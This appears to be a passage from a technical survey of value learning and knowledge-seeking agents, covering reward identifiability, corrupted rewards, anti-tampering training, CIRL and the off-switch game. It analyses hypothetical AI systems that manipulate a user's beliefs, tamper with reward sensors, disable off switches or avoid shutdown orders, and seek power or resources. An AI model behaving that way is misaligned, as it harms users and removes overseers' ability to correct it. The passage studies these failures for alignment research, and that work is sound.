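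London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, prove that under broad conditions it has strictly positive expected utility for an agent to reflect on its values before it acts. Their proof assumes that the agent's present value for an option equals the average value it expects to give that option after reflection, which closely parallels conservation of expected ethics. This assumption excludes agents that can manipulate their own reflection to reach a convenient conclusion, so the theorem does not apply to them.

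Even an agent that learns a person's values without bias may have a reason to change them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories. He rates this at −100 at first, but at 100 once it has turned him into a conspiracy theorist. If the system maximizes his satisfaction at each moment over more than two steps, it always shows him conspiracy theories. It can do this without misreading any evidence, because Bob does come to want them.

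Fixing the objective at Bob's initial values would prevent this, but if he started out as a conspiracy theorist, the system would work to keep him one. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for such cases and find that each either risks unwanted influence or is so restrictive that the system should often do nothing. They also observe that influence can look desirable in a different situation with the same ratings. A patient who hates exercise and grows to love it could have the same ratings as Bob, and most people would want the system to help her.

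## What evidence can establish about a utility function

Bob's AI system got its way by changing what he wanted. A learner that never steers its evidence, whether by influencing people or by tampering with their feedback, still has to infer what people want, and even unlimited data may not be enough.

Most research on this inference concerns reward functions, which the learner then uses as utility functions.

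### One behavior, opposite goals

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from someone's behavior. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which contains all her rationality and biases and turns the reward function into behavior. They assume the learner already knows her environment and can predict everything she does, so watching her longer would add nothing. The learner still has to separate what she wants from how she plans.

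Suppose the owner of the household robot cleans her kitchen every Saturday and never cleans her study. At least four explanations fit:

| How she chooses | What she wants | What a robot serving those wants would do |
|---|---|---|
| She does what she likes best | A clean kitchen and a messy study | Clean only the kitchen |
| She does what she likes least | A messy kitchen and a clean study | Clean only the study |
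| She does the same thing whatever she wants | Nothing in particular | Anything |
| She does what she likes best, but puts off paperwork | Both rooms clean | Clean both |

Her Saturdays fit all four explanations equally well. Most people would pick the last one because of what they know about people in general. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behavior and any reward function, some planner produces that behavior from that function. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always output the behavior. Watching someone in many environments resolves some other ambiguities about reward, but not necessarily this one, since a strange enough planner can account for the new behavior too.

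Scientists usually deal with strange hypotheses by preferring simple ones, as AIXI does with its universal prior. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that outputs its planner and reward function. Running the planner on the reward function reproduces the behavior, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behavior itself. But the first three explanations in the table are barely longer than that. The first only adds a rule that gives a reward of 1 to whatever she does.

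The realistic explanation also has to specify which tasks she puts off and how strongly. If that takes 1,000 bits more than the rule in the first explanation, a universal prior gives the realistic explanation 2^1000 times less weight.

Simplicity also doesn't distinguish the realistic explanation from its opposite, in which she wants both rooms dirty and her planner pursues the reverse of what she wants. Reversing both the planner and the reward function leaves her behavior unchanged and takes only a few extra bits, and which version is shorter depends on the programming language.

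The choice of language is also the main loophole in the result. Someone could design a language in which the correct explanation has a one-character program, but only if they already knew that explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their claims to "reasonable" languages, in which operations like reversing a sign are short.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" proves that the odd explanations of an agent's behavior are simple, but only conjectures that realistic ones are complex. It supports the conjecture by pointing to how intricate human biases are. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic model of how people plan would have to reproduce such details. People from different cultures also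 explain the same behavior differently, and one person may change her mind about whether a choice was rational.

A learner therefore needs assumptions about rationality or reward that it cannot get from observation, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. People seem to share many of these, since they often agree about when someone is being irrational. A common assumption in machine learning is noisy rationality, under which a person usually picks the best option and makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones. It fails when she makes the same mistake repeatedly, because the learner concludes that she wanted the result.

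### What each kind of data leaves open

Even if the learner has the right planner, different reward functions can produce identical data. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out which ones do, assuming unlimited data and rewards that may depend on the state, the action and the next state.

Two changes to a reward function are especially hard to detect. The first, potential shaping, adds a bonus for entering a state and takes it back, adjusted for discounting, when the agent leaves. The second redistributes reward among the possible results of an action while keeping the average the same. For example, if cleaning works nine times in ten, a reward of 1 for a clean room and 0 for a dirty one averages 0.9. A reward of 0.5 for a clean room and 4.5 for a dirty one also averages 0.9, even though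 it rewards failure more than success.

| Unlimited data of this kind | What it leaves undetermined |
|---|---|
| All optimal policies | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal in every state |
| The policy of a noisily rational person | Potential shaping and redistribution among results |
| Choices between lotteries over complete histories | The scale of reward, potential shaping that treats all starting states alike, and rewards for unreachable events |
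| Noisy comparisons of complete histories | The same, except for the scale |
| Noisy comparisons of history fragments of any length | Only rewards for impossible events |

A learner can infer more about a utility function from noisy comparisons than from perfect ones. Someone who never makes mistakes always picks the better of two histories, whether its utility is higher by 1 or by 2. Under the standard noise model, with the noise level set at 1, someone who does make mistakes picks it 73% of the time if the difference is 1 and 88% of the time if it is 2, so the learner can infer the size of the difference from her error rate. This works only if the learner has exactly the right model of her mistakes, and Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that real people rarely fit such a model.

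Much of this ambiguity is harmless if the robot only has to act optimally in the environment where it learned, but the ambiguity left by perfect comparisons can matter even there. If the robot knows only that its owner prefers a spotless room to a tidy one and a tidy one to a wrecked one, it can't tell whether to risk wrecking a tidy room to get it spotless.

The ambiguity becomes much more serious when the environment changes. Suppose the robot learns from a noisily rational person in a house where cleaning works nine times in ten. The data fit a reward of 1 for a clean room and 0 for a dirty one, but they fit rewards of 11.8 and −97.2 just as well, because both functions give cleaning an expected reward of 0.9. If the robot moves to a house where cleaning works eight times in ten, the expected reward of cleaning is 0.8 under the first function and −10 under the second.

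Skalse and colleagues prove that if an action has different effects in a new environment, then for any expected reward one chooses, some reward function fits the original data and gives the action that expected reward there. The result requires that reward can depend on what happens after the action, because reward that depends only on the state and the action can't be redistributed among outcomes. Combining kinds of data with different ambiguities, or collecting data in several environments, also helps narrow down the reward function.

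Nate Soares discusses a more practical form of this problem in *The Value Learning Problem*. A system that learns values from labeled examples may generalize in a way its designers didn't expect (an unforeseen induction). If every photograph labeled "clean" also shows an empty room, the labels fit "clean" and "empty" equally well, and a robot trained on them might keep the family out of the house. Soares also raises the ontology problem that de Blanc's map between corridors was meant to solve.

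### When the feedback may be false

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, consider an agent that can't be sure the rewards it receives are accurate. Each state has a true reward, and a corruption function determines the reward the agent observes there. In one of their examples, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward.

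They measure performance by regret, which is how much less true reward an agent expects than an optimal agent that knows the environment. Their impossibility theorem concerns a class of environments M. The possible rewards are evenly spaced numbers from 0 to 1, and M allows every true reward function and every corruption function over those rewards. Then for every policy π, starting state s₀ and time t:

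```
Reg(M, π, s₀, t) ≥ ½ · max_π′ Reg(M, π′, s₀, t)
```

Reg(M, π, s₀, t) is the regret of policy π in the environment in M where that regret is highest. No policy can therefore have a worst-case regret below half that of the worst possible policy.

The proof pairs each environment with a mirror image that replaces every true reward r with 1 − r and changes the corruption function so that the agent observes exactly what it did before. The agent therefore behaves the same way in both. If it earns 7 over ten steps in one, it earns 3 in the other. If the best policy would earn 10 in each, the agent's regrets are 3 and 7. The larger of the two regrets is always at least 5, which is half the worst policy's regret of 10. Armstrong and Mindermann apply the same theorem to human behavior, since a learner that knows nothing about the planner is in the same position as one whose rewards may be arbitrarily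 corrupt.

Everitt and colleagues then make the problem easier by assuming that at most a fixed number of states give false rewards, the agent can't get stuck anywhere, and high rewards are common. Even so, they construct cases in which an ordinary reward maximizer loses nearly all the reward it could have earned. With 100 states that might be corrupt, it loses 0.99 per step in the long run.

An agent that treats observed rewards only as evidence about true rewards can do just as badly as one that maximizes observed rewards. It knows that some states give false rewards, but it learns about a state's reward only while it is in that state, so observations from other states can't show which rewards are false. It therefore settles on the state that looks best, which may be one that gives a false reward.

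Everitt and colleagues' solution is decoupled feedback, in which the agent can learn about the reward of one state while it is in another. Suppose the robot moves between three rooms and knows that feedback is false in at most one of them:

| Where the robot is | Feedback about the kitchen | Feedback about the hall | Feedback about the shower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hall | 1 | 0 | 0 |
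| Shower | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An ordinary reinforcement learner sees only each room's feedback about itself, which is 1 for the kitchen, 0 for the hall and 1 for the shower. It can't tell whether the kitchen's feedback is wrong, the shower's is wrong, or neither is. With decoupled feedback, rooms also give feedback about each other, so the robot can take a majority vote on each room's value and learn that the shower is worth 0.

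Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can learn the true reward function in finite expected time if at most q states give false feedback, the agent can reach every state, and it can observe each state's reward either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q states. If the agent uses this information well, its average regret falls to zero.

The guarantee is weak in practice. For an agent that explores at random, with 100 states, ten actions and any state at most ten steps away on average, the proof's bound on learning time is about 4 × 10^27 steps. The guarantee also assumes that errors depend on where the robot is, not on what the feedback is about. If the owner wrongly believes that the shower is wonderful and says so in every room, the majority vote repeats her mistake. Stories, human demonstrations and careful human evaluations can provide decoupled feedback, but any of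 them may contain systematic errors of this kind.

### Approval for actions not taken

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) turn decoupling into a training method in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*. A supervisor rates how desirable an action is, taking its long-term consequences into account, so the agent can optimize myopically by picking the action with the highest expected approval.

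Approval alone doesn't stop tampering. Suppose the robot can press a button that adds 10 to whatever score it receives next. The owner gives cleaning an approval of 1 and pressing the button an approval of 0, but the robot receives 10 for pressing. Uesato and colleagues therefore have the agent sample two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one and asks for approval of the other, called the query. Only the query's score affects training.

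| Action taken | Query | Owner's approval of the query | Score received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 1 | 1 |
| Clean | Press the button | 0 | 0 |
| Press the button | Clean | 1 | 11 |
| Press the button | Press the button | 0 | 10 |

If the robot is equally likely to choose either action, queries about cleaning score 6 on average and queries about pressing score 5. The difference is 1, as it would be without the button. Pressing raises the score of whichever query accompanies it, so training does not favor pressing.

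For the policy-gradient update, in which the score multiplies the change to the network, the argument takes one line. Let δ(k) be the approval of query k, c the amount that tampering adds, and g(k) the direction of change that makes k more likely:

```
E[(δ(k) + c) · g(k)] = E[δ(k) · g(k)] + E[c] · E[g(k)] = E[δ(k) · g(k)]
```

The agent chooses the query independently of the action that caused c, so the expectation of c times g(k) is the product of their expectations. The expectation of g(k) is always zero, so the term containing c disappears. The supervisor doesn't need to recognize tampering for this to work. In a simulated 3D environment that allowed tampering, Uesato and colleagues found that standard algorithms tampered, while theirs avoided it and still performed the task well.

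The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to every query's score. Uesato and colleagues concede that this assumption excludes many realistic cases. If the robot could install a program that gives a high score only to queries about pressing buttons, decoupling wouldn't help. The supervisor also has to understand the environment well enough to approve the right actions.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) also combines myopic optimization with approval that looks ahead, to mitigate reward hacking that takes several steps. Suppose the robot could tape a picture over its camera on Monday and collect undeserved rewards for the rest of the week. Ordinary training credits Monday's action with those later rewards, while myopic training credits it only with what it earns on Monday, including the supervisor's approval. The supervisor might still approve an innocent-looking step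 toward a trick she doesn't foresee, or reject a good plan she doesn't understand.

### Learning as cooperation

In inverse reinforcement learning, the person behaves as if nobody were learning from her. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead models a person and a robot as two players in one game. At each step both act and both receive the same reward, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), which depends on the state s, the person's action aᴴ, the robot's action aᴿ and a parameter θ that describes what the person wants. Only she knows θ, and the robot starts with a probability distribution over it. The robot always has the same objective, to maximize her reward. If it learns that she wants coffee, it tries to get her coffee but doesn't start wanting coffee itself.

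This arrangement gives her a reason to teach. In one example, the person can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each, and then the robot makes 90 of one item or 50 of both. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples:

| What she makes | Its value | What the robot then makes | Its value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
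| One of each | 1 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

Making two staples would be her best choice if she were working alone, but it would lead the robot to overestimate her preference for staples. By choosing differently, she gives up 0.02 in utility and gains more than 4. Designers who assume that people demonstrate what would be best if they were acting alone will therefore misread people who are trying to teach.

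*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that watching a perfectly rational person who isn't trying to teach gives only limited evidence about her goal when her actions suit more than one. Suppose a robot thinks its owner is equally likely to want the floor washed or merely free of dust. Only mopping washes it, but mopping and vacuuming remove dust equally well. If she mops, the robot's belief that she wants the floor washed rises only to 2/3, because a perfectly rational owner who only wanted the dust gone would also mop half the time.

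Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume in their optimal solutions that the two players can coordinate perfectly before the game begins, but they acknowledge that nobody can program a person to follow the agreed strategy.

### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), the same team asked whether a robot that is uncertain about θ would let a person turn it off. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either let it proceed or switch it off. Switching off is worth 0, and the action is worth U to the person, who knows U.

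Suppose the household robot wants to try a new floor cleaner. It assigns a 60% chance that the cleaner is worth 10 to its owner and a 40% chance that it damages the floor and is worth −5. Acting immediately is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 4. If the robot waits for her decision and she always decides correctly, it proceeds only when the cleaner is good, which is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot therefore leaves its off switch alone, because her decision gives it information about the cleaner's value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a perfectly rational person, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks U, the action's value to that person, could be either positive or negative.

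If she sometimes makes mistakes, the robot has to weigh her error rate against its own uncertainty:

| Robot's confidence that the cleaner is good | Value of acting immediately | Value of waiting if she never errs | Value of waiting if she errs 10% of the time | Error rate above which the robot won't wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4 | 6 | 5.2 | 25% |
| 95% | 9.25 | 9.5 | 8.53 | 2.6% |
| 99.9% | 9.985 | 9.99 | 8.99 | 0.05% |

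An agent can be right not to offer a person an off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool.

Hadfield-Menell et al.'s analysis of human error in the off-switch game assumes that the robot's beliefs follow a normal distribution and that the person is noisily rational. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls those assumptions typically unrealistic and solves the game for any beliefs and any pattern of errors. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) model the person as sending a message about her preferences and again find that the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain about her utility.

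### When the robot stops deferring

The last row of the off-switch table contains the main objection to this approach. The robot defers because it expects to learn something, so its reason to defer shrinks as it learns. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the problem of fully updated deference. Once the robot has taken in all the evidence it expects to get, its remaining uncertainty gives it no reason to accept correction. Even before then, it may not need to wait for the person's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable its off switch, consult those sources and decide for itself.

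A robot that knows its owner's utility function U exactly no longer needs correcting, and if she might make a mistake, overruling her serves her better. But a robot can also become certain of something false, for example by assuming that she leaves her study messy because she likes it that way.

The limits on identifying a reward function may leave the robot permanently uncertain about what the human wants. That uncertainty gives it a reason to wait for her decision only if the decision would reduce it. Designers could also make the robot less certain than its evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this strengthens its incentive to wait but makes it less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

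*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows what can happen when the robot's model is wrong from the start. In its example, a risky action is worth 2 − 52θ to the person and a safe one is worth 1, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error, so that the robot believes the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ. A robot with this error thinks the risky action is worth either 2 or 54, both more than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever it learns about θ and whatever the person tells it.

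The error and θ = 1 occur together 5% of the time, and each time the person loses 50. That lowers the game's expected value by 2.5, and no outcome is worth more than 2, so the game has a negative expected value. Adding an off switch doesn't help, because the faulty robot ignores it. The earlier theorems don't apply because they assume that the robot has correct beliefs about θ.

If the designers program the robot to shut down whenever the person tells it to, she can order the safe action and then a shutdown. She gets 1 if the robot works properly and 0 if it doesn't, for an average of 0.9. But a faulty robot will avoid situations in which she can give a shutdown order, if it can. Carey also tries a version of Armstrong's idea of compensating the robot for being switched off, in which shutdown is worth as much to the robot as continuing from that point. This works if the robot loses a little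 utility by avoiding the switch and fails if it gains a little, for instance by reusing the switch's parts.

Other researchers had already proposed a check for wrong models, in which the robot follows orders for a fixed number of steps and then tests whether its model predicts them accurately. Carey objects that a robot protected against only some kinds of error will still resist correction when its model has another kind. An off switch matters most when the designers' other safeguards have failed, so he argues it should depend on one small, verified piece of code rather than on the whole prior being right.

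## Knowledge-seeking agents

A value learner depends on people for its objective, and it can misread them or manipulate what they tell it. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) proposes an agent that needs no teacher and gets no reward. Its only goal is to explore its world as well as possible. Orseau places it "halfway between Solomonoff Induction and AIXI". Like AIXI, it chooses actions, but it does so to improve its predictions.

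In Ring and Orseau's version, the utility of a history is the negative of its prior weight:

```
u(h) = −ρ(h)
```

Utility rises as observations rule out candidate programs. The horizon function counts only the utility m steps ahead, so the agent tries to know as much as possible by then, and it doesn't matter when it learns each thing before that point.

Suppose the household robot considers three programs with weights 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. If it covers the camera, all three predict an image of a clean room, so it rules out nothing and its utility is −1. If it cleans, the first two predict a clean room and the third predicts a dirty one. The robot then has a 3/4 chance of a utility of −3/4 and a 1/4 chance of −1/4, for an average of −0.625. It therefore cleans, although its utility function doesn't reward a clean room.

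### Why it leaves the delusion box alone

The prediction-seeking agent uses the delusion box to make its observations perfectly predictable, which a knowledge-seeking agent tries to avoid. Suppose, as before, that the worlds that contain a box have a combined weight of 1/8 and that the agent's actual world has a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. If the agent programs the box to show a series of pictures, every world with a box predicts those pictures, so seeing them rules out none of these worlds. The weight ρ(h) can't fall below 1/8 while the agent looks only at its own pictures, but real observations can bring it down toward 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰.

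Ring and Orseau conclude that the knowledge-seeking agent "will not consistently use the delusion box". It might still use the box briefly, for example to find out what the box does.

Strictly, the argument covers only an agent that already knows which environment it is in. Such an agent can still seek knowledge because Ring and Orseau replace ρ with the true environment only where the agent predicts its observations. Its utility depends on the prior ρ, so it chooses the actions that would rule out the most programs for an agent that started with ρ. Ring and Orseau expect an agent that has to learn its environment to behave similarly, but they don't argue for this separately.

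The argument also assumes that the agent can foresee what its own program for the box will display. Ring and Orseau's agent can do this because it has unlimited computing power. A real robot could set the box to show the results of a long calculation it hadn't done, and each result might surprise it.

Ring and Orseau also argue that a knowledge-seeking agent doesn't become a survival agent even when the environment can overwrite its program, unlike a reward maximizer with a delusion box, which may. They consider a simpler agent that gets a utility of 1 whenever an observation differs from its prediction. This agent has to survive, because a replacement program would receive predictable observations. But survival isn't enough, since the agent also has to keep finding things that surprise it.

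For these reasons, Ring and Orseau suggest that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for an artificial general intelligence in a world with "many ways to deceive oneself". They do not consider how its behavior would affect anyone else.

### Surprise and information

Ring and Orseau's candidate worlds are deterministic, so any observation the agent couldn't predict with certainty rules out at least one of them. If the candidates can be stochastic, an unpredictable observation need not rule out any. For example, if the robot points its camera at a television showing static, every frame is extremely unlikely, so ρ(h) falls quickly, but the robot learns nothing about its world. With a utility of −ρ(h), it would have a reason to watch static forever.

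Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments*, solve this by making utility depend on information gain, the change in the agent's beliefs. They measure uncertainty by entropy. A belief split evenly between two possibilities has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain belief has an entropy of 0. The gain from an observation is the entropy of the agent's beliefs about its environment before the observation minus the entropy afterwards. Its expected value for an action is:

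```
Σ_q P(q | h) · Σₒ P(o | q) · log₂( P(o | q) / ρ(o) )
```

P(q | h) is the agent's current probability for the environment q, P(o | q) is the probability of the observation o after that action if q is the true environment, and ρ(o) is the agent's overall probability for o. If all the candidate environments assign the same probabilities to the observations, each ratio P(o | q)/ρ(o) is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the agent expects to learn nothing, however random the outcome.

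If the robot knows that cleaning works nine times in ten, each attempt gives it an average of 0.47 bits of surprise but no information about its world. If it instead considers success rates of 0.9 and 0.5 equally likely, it expects a clean image with probability 0.7, which gives 0.88 bits of surprise on average. About 0.73 bits of this would remain even if it knew the rate, so it gains about 0.15 bits of information about the rate. A clean image raises its confidence in the higher rate from 50% to 64%, and a dirty one lowers it to 17%.

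There are three main versions of the agent. The square agent has a utility of −ρ(o) for each observation, the Shannon agent has −log₂ ρ(o), and the information-gain agent has the gain. Their expected utilities for a single step are:

| Robot's action | Square | Shannon | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover the camera, with a certain result | −1 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Clean, with a known success rate of 0.9 | −0.82 | 0.47 bits | 0 bits |
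| Clean, with a rate of either 0.9 or 0.5 | −0.58 | 0.88 bits | 0.15 bits |
| Watch static with 1,024 equally likely patterns | −0.001 | 10 bits | 0 bits |

The square and Shannon agents both prefer the static, while the information-gain agent prefers to clean when it doesn't know the success rate. It eventually loses interest in cleaning, because its uncertainty about the rate starts at 1 bit and it can't expect to gain more than that in total.

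The square and Shannon agents can disagree because the Shannon agent gives much more weight to rare events. Suppose a screen has a 75% chance of staying blank and a 25% chance of showing one of 1,024 equally likely patterns. The Shannon agent prefers watching this screen to watching a coin toss, because it expects 3.3 bits of surprise from the screen and 1 bit from the coin. The square agent prefers the coin, which it values at −0.5, to the screen, which it values at −0.56.

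In a deterministic world, the Shannon agent's expected surprise equals its expected information gain, because all its uncertainty about the next observation comes from not knowing which program is the true one. With the three programs in the earlier example, cleaning is worth 0.81 bits by either measure.

### What these agents learn

An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal for a class of environments if, with probability 1 in every environment in the class, the value of its behavior approaches the best possible value from its current situation. According to *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015), both the Shannon agent and the information-gain agent achieve this for all deterministic computable environments. Orseau had already proved that his original agent is strongly asymptotically optimal with a class of horizon functions.

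The universal prior includes programs that stop printing observations partway through, and these programs can undermine these agents. The 2015 paper gives an example in which only one action can distinguish two environments, and an agent may fail to seek that knowledge.

The strongest result is for the information-gain agent, which also works in stochastic environments. Orseau and colleagues show that it learns to predict the consequences of actions it doesn't take. This matters because an agent can easily learn to predict the results of its usual actions without learning what other actions would do.

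AIXI is not guaranteed to keep exploring. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, give an example of an AIXI-type agent that stops. Action 0 always gives a reward of 1/2. Action 1 gives 0 at first but may start to give 1 at some unknown step, and the agent initially thinks there is a 50% chance that this will never happen. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying action 1 once at the start is worth 0.59, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that it will ever give a reward falls to 1 in 103. Another attempt is then worth at most 0.46, so the agent never tries again.

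A knowledge-seeking agent in this world would learn nothing from action 0, so even a small doubt about action 1 would give it a reason to keep testing action 1. A reward maximizer gives up reward whenever it explores, but *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that knowledge-seeking agents don't have to balance exploring against using what they already know.

### Experiments in a small maze

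In *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017), Aslanides, Leike and Hutter tested the three versions in a 10 × 10 grid maze. The agent can move in four directions or stay still, and it sees only whether each neighboring tile is a wall. One tile is a dispenser that gives a reward of 100 with probability 0.75. The researchers approximated the ideal agents with a planner that looked six steps ahead, and they averaged results over 50 runs.

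The agents had one of two kinds of starting beliefs. In the first, the agent knew the layout of the maze and had to learn only where the dispenser was. Once it found the dispenser, it had nothing left to learn, and the only surprises came from the dispenser's random payouts. The square and Shannon agents therefore stayed at the dispenser, while the information-gain agent wandered at random and so explored slightly more of the maze.

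In the second, the agent was also uncertain about the walls and the dispensers' payout rates. All three agents explored more, and the information-gain agent outperformed the other two by a wide margin. In one run, it came across the dispenser soon after step 36 and moved on, and by step 440 it had found over 90% of the maze. A reward maximizer with the same starting beliefs effectively stopped exploring around step 150.

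Planning was harder for the Shannon agent because its utility, the surprise of an observation, grows without bound as the observation's probability approaches zero. The planner needs to know the range of possible utilities, so the researchers had to choose an arbitrary maximum. The square agent's utility always lies between −1 and 0. If the information-gain agent starts with equal belief in every candidate environment, its gain can't exceed the entropy of those starting beliefs.

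These experiments confirm that the agents behave as their definitions imply. They don't test whether a knowledge-seeking agent is safe, because the maze contains nothing the agent could break and nobody it could harm.

### Destructive exploration

A knowledge-seeking agent has some reason to be careful, since it can't learn anything after it has destroyed itself. Orseau and colleagues show that the information-gain agent avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. But the agent becomes less careful as it has less left to learn. Suppose an experiment would teach it 1 bit but has a probability p of destroying it, and it expects to learn K more bits if it survives. It expects to learn K bits without the experiment and 1 + (1 − p)K with it, so the experiment is worthwhile if p is below 1/K. The agent accepts a risk of up to 2% with 50 bits left to learn, and up to 20% with 5 bits left.

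Researchers have also used knowledge seeking to help reward maximizers explore. The agent BayesExp maximizes information gain in bursts whenever the expected gain is above a threshold that falls over time. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) describes another agent, Inq, which is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more. For a suitable discount function, Inq's value approaches the optimal value with probability 1 in any computable environment.

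Suppose no course of action in the true environment leads to almost maximal reward forever. Cohen and colleagues prove that, for any event, an agent with Inq's guarantee will then with probability 1 either cause the event or lose the ability to cause it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is eventually either destroyed or what they call incapacitated, meaning so restricted that it can't destroy itself.

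The proof begins by showing that the agent must try everything. Suppose the agent is a robot that has driven off the top of the stairs five times and decides never to do it again. Some computable environment matches everything it has seen so far but gives maximal reward forever after the sixth fall. The robot must do well in every computable environment, so it must eventually fall again, and the same argument applies after every later fall. If each fall has a 1% chance of destroying the robot, its chance of surviving 500 falls is about 0.7%, and its chance of surviving forever is zero.

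A slightly weaker version of the theorem covers BayesExp, whose value approaches the optimum only on average over time. Neither version directly covers a pure knowledge-seeking agent, because both concern agents that learn to maximize reward. Still, BayesExp and Inq explore by the information-gain agent's rule, and both end up destroyed or incapacitated. The theorem does not specify how long this takes. Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring when it judges the risk too great.

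The event in the theorem doesn't have to involve the agent. If the robot always has some way to burn the house down, an agent with this guarantee will eventually do it.

Cohen and colleagues propose Mentee, an agent that lets a mentor choose its exploratory actions. The more Mentee expects to learn, the more likely it is to ask the mentor to act. They prove that Mentee eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of asking falls to zero. In a simple environment with irreversible mistakes and a weak mentor, it did better than both the mentor and the asymptotically optimal agents. While exploring, Mentee is only as safe as its mentor's choices. The rest of the time, it is an ordinary reward maximizer and has the same reasons to tamper.

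### Indifference to everyone else

Even an agent that explored without damaging itself would have no reason to help anyone. Once the household robot knows how often cleaning works, it gains nothing by cleaning. It might prefer to flood the kitchen, since it hasn't seen that before and can't predict how its owner would react. Her distress would matter to it only as an observation, and after it had learned to predict her reactions, neither her happiness nor her distress would affect its utility.

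The owner might want to switch the robot off at this point, but it would have a reason to stop her. Ring and Orseau accept that their agent "must still prevent the environment from modifying it" to keep choosing its actions intelligently. This agent isn't distracted by the delusion box, so it uses all its intelligence to investigate its surroundings, including the people in them. Its ability to avoid self-deception benefits people only if they want it to pursue its goal effectively.

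Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) warn in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* that even an AI scientist pursuing truth purely out of curiosity could seek power in ways that conflict with human interests. They also make the stronger claim that universal agents have a built-in drive toward power.

### Do universal agents maximize empowerment?

Empowerment measures how much control an agent has over what it observes next. Formally, it is the largest amount of information that the agent's choice of actions can carry about the outcome. If the robot is in a hall where four actions lead reliably to four different rooms, its empowerment is 2 bits. In a locked closet where every action has the same result, its empowerment is 0. Empowerment differs from information gain, since a robot that knows the hall perfectly still has 2 bits of empowerment there but has nothing to learn.

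Hayashi and Takahashi start from Self-AIXI, a 2023 design that approximates AIXI by predicting its own future actions, which avoids an exhaustive search through every plan. As it learns, its policy approaches the optimal one. They define a quantity called variational empowerment, which in simplified form is:

```
variational empowerment = empowerment − distance from the optimal policy
```

As the agent learns, the distance falls to zero. Hayashi and Takahashi conclude that the agent maximizes variational empowerment, and that power-seeking is therefore a direct result of becoming optimal as well as a way to get reward.

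The conclusion doesn't follow, because the formula has two terms and learning is only shown to improve the second. When the distance reaches zero, variational empowerment equals ordinary empowerment, which may be low. Suppose the robot must choose permanently between the closet, where it receives a reward of 1 per step, and the hall, where it receives 0.9. The optimal policy is to enter the closet. A learner that copies this policy perfectly has a distance of zero and an empowerment of zero, although its empowerment in the hall would have been 2 bits.

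Hayashi and Takahashi also include the distance in Self-AIXI's rule for choosing actions, unlike the original design. Their appendix acknowledges that this term can disappear when the optimal policy always picks a single action, which leaves the ordinary rule for maximizing reward. They further argue that AIXI's planning includes a drive to reduce uncertainty. But the agent that gave up on action 1 after step 100 was still uncertain about it, and stopped because finding out was no longer worth the reward it would lose. The paper reports no experiments.

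A knowledge-seeking agent can come into conflict with people even without a separate drive toward power. If a knowledge-seeking robot doesn't know what is in its owner's locked study, it has a reason to get the key. It would also have reason to acquire more energy, better instruments and freedom from interruption, because these would let it run more experiments.

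## Does changing what the objective ranges over make it less arbitrary?

The knowledge-seeking robot wants the key to the study only because its designers defined utility as information. They could have defined it as clean floors, dirty floors or the number of closed doors, and the recursion would have worked equally well. Whether any other objective is less arbitrary depends on what the word means. People use it for at least three complaints:

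- An objective is unconstrained if the theory would accept any other objective in its place.
- An objective is unjustified if nobody can give a good reason to pursue it instead of another.
- An objective is mismatched if it differs from what the agent's designers want.

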